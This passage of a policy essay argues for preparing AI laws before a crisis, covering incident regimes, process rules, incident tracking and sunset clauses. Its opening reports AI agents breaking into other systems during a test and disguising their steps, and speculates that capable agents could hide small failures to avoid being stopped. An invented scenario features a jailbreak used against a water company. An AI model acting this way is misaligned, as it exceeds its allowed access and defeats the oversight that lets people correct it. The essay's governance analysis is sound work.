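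COVID-19 is a less encouraging precedent. It harmed every country, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States. They still have not agreed on where the virus came from. An AI-assisted attack could start a similar dispute over its origin, especially if a government suspected a rival of ordering it.

### An incident too damaging to learn from

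An incident can serve as a warning only if it leaves people able to respond, and a small failure may not come before a large one. The small failures of 2026 are somewhat reassuring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which models broke into other systems, and none of these incidents did great damage. As long as models attempt things they are not yet good at, people should see clumsy attempts before successful ones.

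That reassurance weakens as the models improve. Some of the agents in July were already disguising their steps, though on a small scale. A more capable agent that expected people to stop it might avoid small failures altogether, so the first incident anyone noticed would be serious. If someone designed a disease with AI's help, the model's role might become clear only after the disease had spread.

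An incident could also do damage that working governments cannot repair. If thieves copied a dangerous model and published it, governments could not recall every copy by passing a law. Mistakes were easier to correct in the London of 1858, because the Board could extend its sewers later if the outfalls were in the wrong place.

Tan raises the same difficulty about liability, since nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone. Tan proposes making developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. That rule could work only if a legislature passed it before the disaster, when the only evidence would be smaller incidents or none at all.

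## What preparation would make a policy window usable

Ministers could write London's bill of 1858 in less than three weeks because the city already had a sewer design and an authority to build it. They only had to add a way to borrow money and decide who would have final approval. After a serious AI incident, lawmakers would have much more to write unless people had done some of the work beforehand.

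Legal text is the furthest along. Congress is considering several bills, three states have laws on frontier developers, and Anthropic has written a draft. But members of Congress have not agreed on whether federal law should override state law. Their staff could draft the alternatives now. One version would replace state rules, another would set a minimum and let states go further, and a third would replace a state rule only where the federal rule was at least as strict. Negotiators would still have to choose, but they would already have studied the wording.

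An authority needs legal powers and people who know how to use them, and hiring the people takes longer than granting the powers. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have the specialists but not the powers. New York has an office with a law to administer, but it still has to find specialists. In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for a British think tank, Shaffer Shane urged the government to start with its own use of AI. Departments would report their own failures, and the technology ministry would build a team able to investigate incidents, so that ministers would not first learn of new harms from the news.

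London paid for its sewers with a local property tax. The closest equivalent for AI is a fee on frontier developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a developer with sales of $50 billion, and $500,000 from one at California's $500 million threshold. Researchers seem to have written much more about what an AI agency should do than about what it would cost.

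Lawmakers also need facts that both sides accept about the cause of an incident. The outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face break-in saw OpenAI's records only because the company let them. A legislature could require developers to keep their agents' records for a fixed period, and could list in advance what an official investigator may take.

Experts will still disagree about what the facts mean, as London's engineers did about the tide. After an AI incident, they might argue over whether the fault was in the model or in the company's supervision of it. A statute can specify who decides, what test to apply and the deadline. NIST did something similar with its cryptography competition, which it ran before anyone urgently needed the result.

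Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want preparation on a far larger scale. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments change course. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Governments would build it before they had agreed to use it, for example by learning how to monitor and control the specialised chips that train the largest models. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction risk should want this ability, because it would also help against terrorism. Building it early makes sense, since the political will to use it may not last long. But their paper is a list of about 400 research questions, so a legislature could not adopt it as it stands.

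### An incident regime for national security

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, March 2025) is a proposal much closer to a bill. It borrows from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, because accidents in those fields could also kill thousands of people within months.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The case might claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack, and support this with narrower claims, such as that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Test results would support the narrower claims. One such test checks whether novices who have the model are any better at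 finding flaws than novices without it.

Ortega defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". The definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes events that "could plausibly lead to" various harms. An employee on a night shift may not know what is plausible for a water treatment plant, but can compare an event with a list of claims. Ortega's definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 a Connecticut nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment building had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

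The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is. The agency would then coordinate the people who could limit the damage.

Once the danger was over, the agency could investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records, and order every relevant developer to change its procedures. American regulators have often done this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed at least two inspectors at every plant. After a Colgan Air crash in 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience.

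The definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because an event cannot weaken a claim they never made. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims such as "no unacceptable cyber risk". That would fix this problem, but the employee on the night shift would again have to judge what "unacceptable" means.

Another weakness became obvious in July 2026. Ortega's regime covers models that a developer has released to the public, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test. Ortega mentions that developers could also write cases for internal use, and any bill based on the proposal should now require them to.

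### An invented attack on a water company

Suppose a developer has claimed in its case that its safeguards stop amateurs from using the model against infrastructure. An employee then discovers that a customer has used it to write code for breaking into a water company's control system. In Ortega's example, a phishing attack on an electricity grid, the report comes after six hours and the investigation 20 days after the report. The other times in this table are invented.

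| Time since discovery | What happens | Part of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | An employee finds the code in the customer's records | None yet |
| 2 hours | Specialists agree that it weakens the claim about safeguards | Definition of an incident |
| 3 hours | The developer blocks the customer and saves the records | The developer's own decision |
| 6 hours | The developer phones the agency and describes the events, their effects and its response | Notice |
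| 7 hours | The agency warns the water company and gives the police the customer's details | Containment |
| 11 hours | The water company finds an intruder and starts running its pumps by hand | Containment |
| 24 hours | The deadline for notice passes | Notice |
| 60 hours | The water company has removed the intruder | Containment |
| 20 days | The agency demands full records and access to the model | Investigation |
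| 40 days | It finds a new jailbreak that also works on two competitors' models | Investigation |
| 50 days | It orders all three developers to test for the jailbreak before releasing models | Rule change |

The phone call at six hours did more good than the legal deadline, because the water company would have found the intruder eighteen hours later if the developer had waited the full 24 hours. A shorter deadline for attacks still in progress, like the one-hour limit for the worst nuclear events, would be worth the extra false alarms.

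It is also unclear when the 24 hours begin. Ortega counts from the discovery that an incident has occurred, so a developer that took three days to decide whether a claim had weakened might still report on time. A statute could start the 24 hours when an employee first notices the event, and allow an incomplete report.

The rest of the timetable depends on someone noticing the incident, and Ortega does not specify how hard developers must look. OpenAI's staff traced the July attack to the company's agents three days after Hugging Face announced it, so a rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have allowed OpenAI to report it four days after that announcement.

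The two competitors' models remain on sale with the same weakness for seven weeks. Ortega's agency coordinates the emergency response, but the proposal does not explicitly include a power to restrict a model in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would provide that power, so the two drafts complement each other quite well.

Ortega would also have one agency both investigate incidents and order changes. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the FAA makes the rules. Congress made the Safety Board fully independent in the 1970s, partly so that it could criticise the regulator. A single AI agency would act faster, but if it had reviewed the developer's case before release, it would have a reason to play down its own mistakes. Ortega doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim or how to keep the changes in proportion to the threat. Developers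 would fight over both, so a bill would have to settle them.

### Laws that gather evidence first

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that some laws produce that evidence. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. A lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they can produce the missing evidence.

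Without such rules, companies choose what others learn. Microsoft never published a report on why its chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also commonly advise companies against writing down hazards, because an engineer's email about a dangerous design can make them lose a lawsuit years later.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules. Developers would register their most powerful models, report on their risks, let outsiders assess them, and document their security and shutdown procedures. The government would see these documents in full, and the public would see edited copies. The most unusual rule would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, so that a company with little documentation would look careless. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully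 adopted only one, by setting up a government institute. American states have since added several, including incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

Casper and colleagues consider the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is fair for registering a model but less so for an independent risk assessment, which requires skilled people and access to confidential information. To the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones, they answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is true of statutes, but a judge who compared two companies' files could raise the standard for the whole industry without a legislative vote.

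These laws passed without a disaster to prompt them. If one occurs, investigators will have records made before anyone knew which facts would be embarrassing.

### Tracking incidents as health agencies track disease

Incident counts are hard to interpret because the number of reports equals the amount of use, times the incidents per unit of use, times the share of incidents reported. For example, reports could triple even as incidents per unit of use halve, if use and the share reported grow enough.

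| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 2 | 1 |
| Share reported | 50% | 75% |
| Reports | 10 | 30 |

Health agencies face the same problem when testing for a disease increases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing their solution, which is to judge an outbreak's phase without waiting for exact numbers. A type of AI incident could be unobserved, rare, expanding rapidly, or "endemic", meaning it continues at a steady level. An endemic type might be under control or not, and a controlled one might become rare again. Each phase would call for a different response, from watching the news to compulsory reports and audits.

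The idea was tested on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and all miles driven each year. The test compared those records with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories. Over 85 months, the two sources put self-driving cars in the same phase only 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance, so the press-based data were almost useless for identifying the phase.

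Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should declare the phase, using the data as one input. Their evidence for relying on experts is much weaker than their evidence against relying on the database. They read the incident reports themselves rather than convening a panel, and they picked out moments when companies had expanded or withdrawn, already knowing what happened later.

They also studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. They found a lasting increase from March 2022, after allowing for media attention and the spread of the tools. They had no count of how often people use such tools, so they estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. They link the increase to the release of two face-swapping programs, but these seem to have come out only in 2023, after the increase began.

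The self-driving comparison is still a strong argument for requiring developers to report both what goes wrong with their models and how much people use them. People plainly want official judgements of this kind. When a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", *The Guardian* reported it four days later as the finding of a study.

### Should a law made in a crisis expire?

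A draft written before a crisis can be a bad one. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, a 2014 article on American financial law, Romano argues that legislators in a crisis feel they must act before anyone understands what happened, so they adopt existing proposals, often ones that policy entrepreneurs designed for different problems. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made auditors check public companies' internal controls. It copied the rule from a 1991 banking law without studying the cost to small companies, and took eight years to exempt even the smallest.

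Romano also distrusts laws that leave the details to agencies, because legislators can take credit for acting and blame the agency for the results. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, required about 400 new rules. The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass* reports that four years later regulators had missed 45 percent of the Act's deadlines and had not proposed 24 percent of the rules.

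She wants crisis laws to have a sunset clause, so that they expire after a fixed period, perhaps five or six years, unless the legislature renews them. Each law would state the tests it has to pass, such as whether its benefits exceed its costs. Independent experts would apply those tests, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, agrees that financial reform follows crashes but fears that it will be too weak. He argues that investors are numerous and badly organised, while banks are few, rich and well organised. Only a crisis gives politicians enough reason to organise the investors. When the crisis passes, the banks regain their advantage, and officials enforce the law weakly until Congress cuts it back. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, gives examples from Dodd-Frank. Regulators never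 adopted its planned limits on bankers' bonuses, and Congress raised the size at which a bank gets the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. He thinks $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion may be too high.

According to Romano, Coffee objects to sunset clauses because the industry would control the review and because agencies and legislators soon correct bad rules anyway. She replies that these objections contradict each other, since an agency that the industry controls would not correct rules properly. But both can be true. An industry that lobbies hard will get rid of rules that are too strict, along with some good ones, and nobody will lobby equally hard to strengthen weak ones. Romano's reply about publicity is better, since it is harder to weaken a law quietly in a congressional hearing than in an agency's technical rulemaking.

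*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the premise that both positions share, finding that a wide range of events, not only crises, leads to financial laws. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Romano relies mainly on reviews of state agencies in the 1970s. Observers judged those reviews successful on the whole, but several states dropped them because they took too much time.

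The most important part of an expiry clause is what happens if the legislature does nothing. In 2023 the US federal programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists reached its expiry date. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed, although nobody had shown that it was a failure. An AI statute with the same clause could lapse the same way, and its opponents would not need a majority.

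Romano discusses, but does not adopt, a way round this proposed by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. Under his proposal, experts would review a programme and Congress would vote on their advice, but the programme would continue unless Congress voted to change it.

| Clause | If legislators do nothing | Main danger | Possible use in an AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The rule ends | Opponents need only cause delay | Emergency power to restrict a model |
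| Review, with a compulsory vote | The rule continues | Legislators vote without studying the advice | Incident reports and audits |
| Review, without a vote | The rule continues | Nobody acts on the advice | Definitions |
| Delegated power | An agency can still change the rule | The agency is slow, or too close to developers | Computing thresholds |

AI laws already contain some of these clauses. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to vote on them. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's computing threshold by itself. That power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

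Romano's warning about outdated rules applies even more to AI than to banking. An agency should be able to correct a computing threshold without waiting five years. Coffee's warning applies better to the duties that developers most want removed, such as audits, which should continue unless the legislature votes to end them. A sunset clause makes most sense for emergency powers that officials might abuse, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model. If Congress could not agree to renew such a power, the reporting duties would remain in force.

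### Objections to planning for a crisis

Companies prepare texts too, and they can afford better lawyers than most campaigners can. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano writes that hurried legislators adopt the proposals of "the policy entrepreneurs to whom they afford access". Frontier developers have plenty of access, which gives other people a good reason to write drafts, since a company's text will look more attractive if it is the only one ready. Legislators still have good reason to read a company's text before rejecting it. They can compare Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act clause by clause, and they would do it better before an incident than in the week after one.

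Planning to use a crisis can also look cynical. Coffee's 2012 article begins with the saying that a good crisis should never go to waste, which would sound dreadful to a newly bereaved family. The worry is about more than appearances, because a crisis can help pass powers that some people already wanted, as it did with the USA Patriot Act. People who prepare an AI law can partly address this worry by publishing the law early, so that critics have time to attack it, and by leaving out anything they would be embarrassed to defend to a victim's family. They should also support measures that would make the crisis less likely, even if those measures weaken the case for their own bill.

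The most serious objection to waiting is that it costs more than acting now. Suppose AI incidents cost $1 billion a year. A modest law would prevent a fifth of the damage and could pass today. A strong law would prevent three-fifths but could pass only after a disaster three years from now. Over ten years, waiting for the strong law would save $4.2 billion. Passing the modest law now and the strong one later would save $4.8 billion, and the modest law might prevent the disaster or make it less severe. Waiting is better only if the modest law would stop the strong one from ever passing, because the modest law alone would save just $2 billion.

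So far the modest laws do not seem to have had that effect. Illinois copied most of SB 53 and added audits. A weak federal law that overrode the states would be more dangerous, since no state could then improve on it.

Some preparation is useful even if a policy window never opens. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could mean hospitals that can treat patients when their computers fail, or water companies whose staff still know how to run the pumps by hand.

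Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because they think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to build than to defend against. This is a strong objection to relying on resilience alone, but a weaker one to building resilience alongside new laws, since a hospital can practise for a computer failure this year whether or not Congress passes anything.
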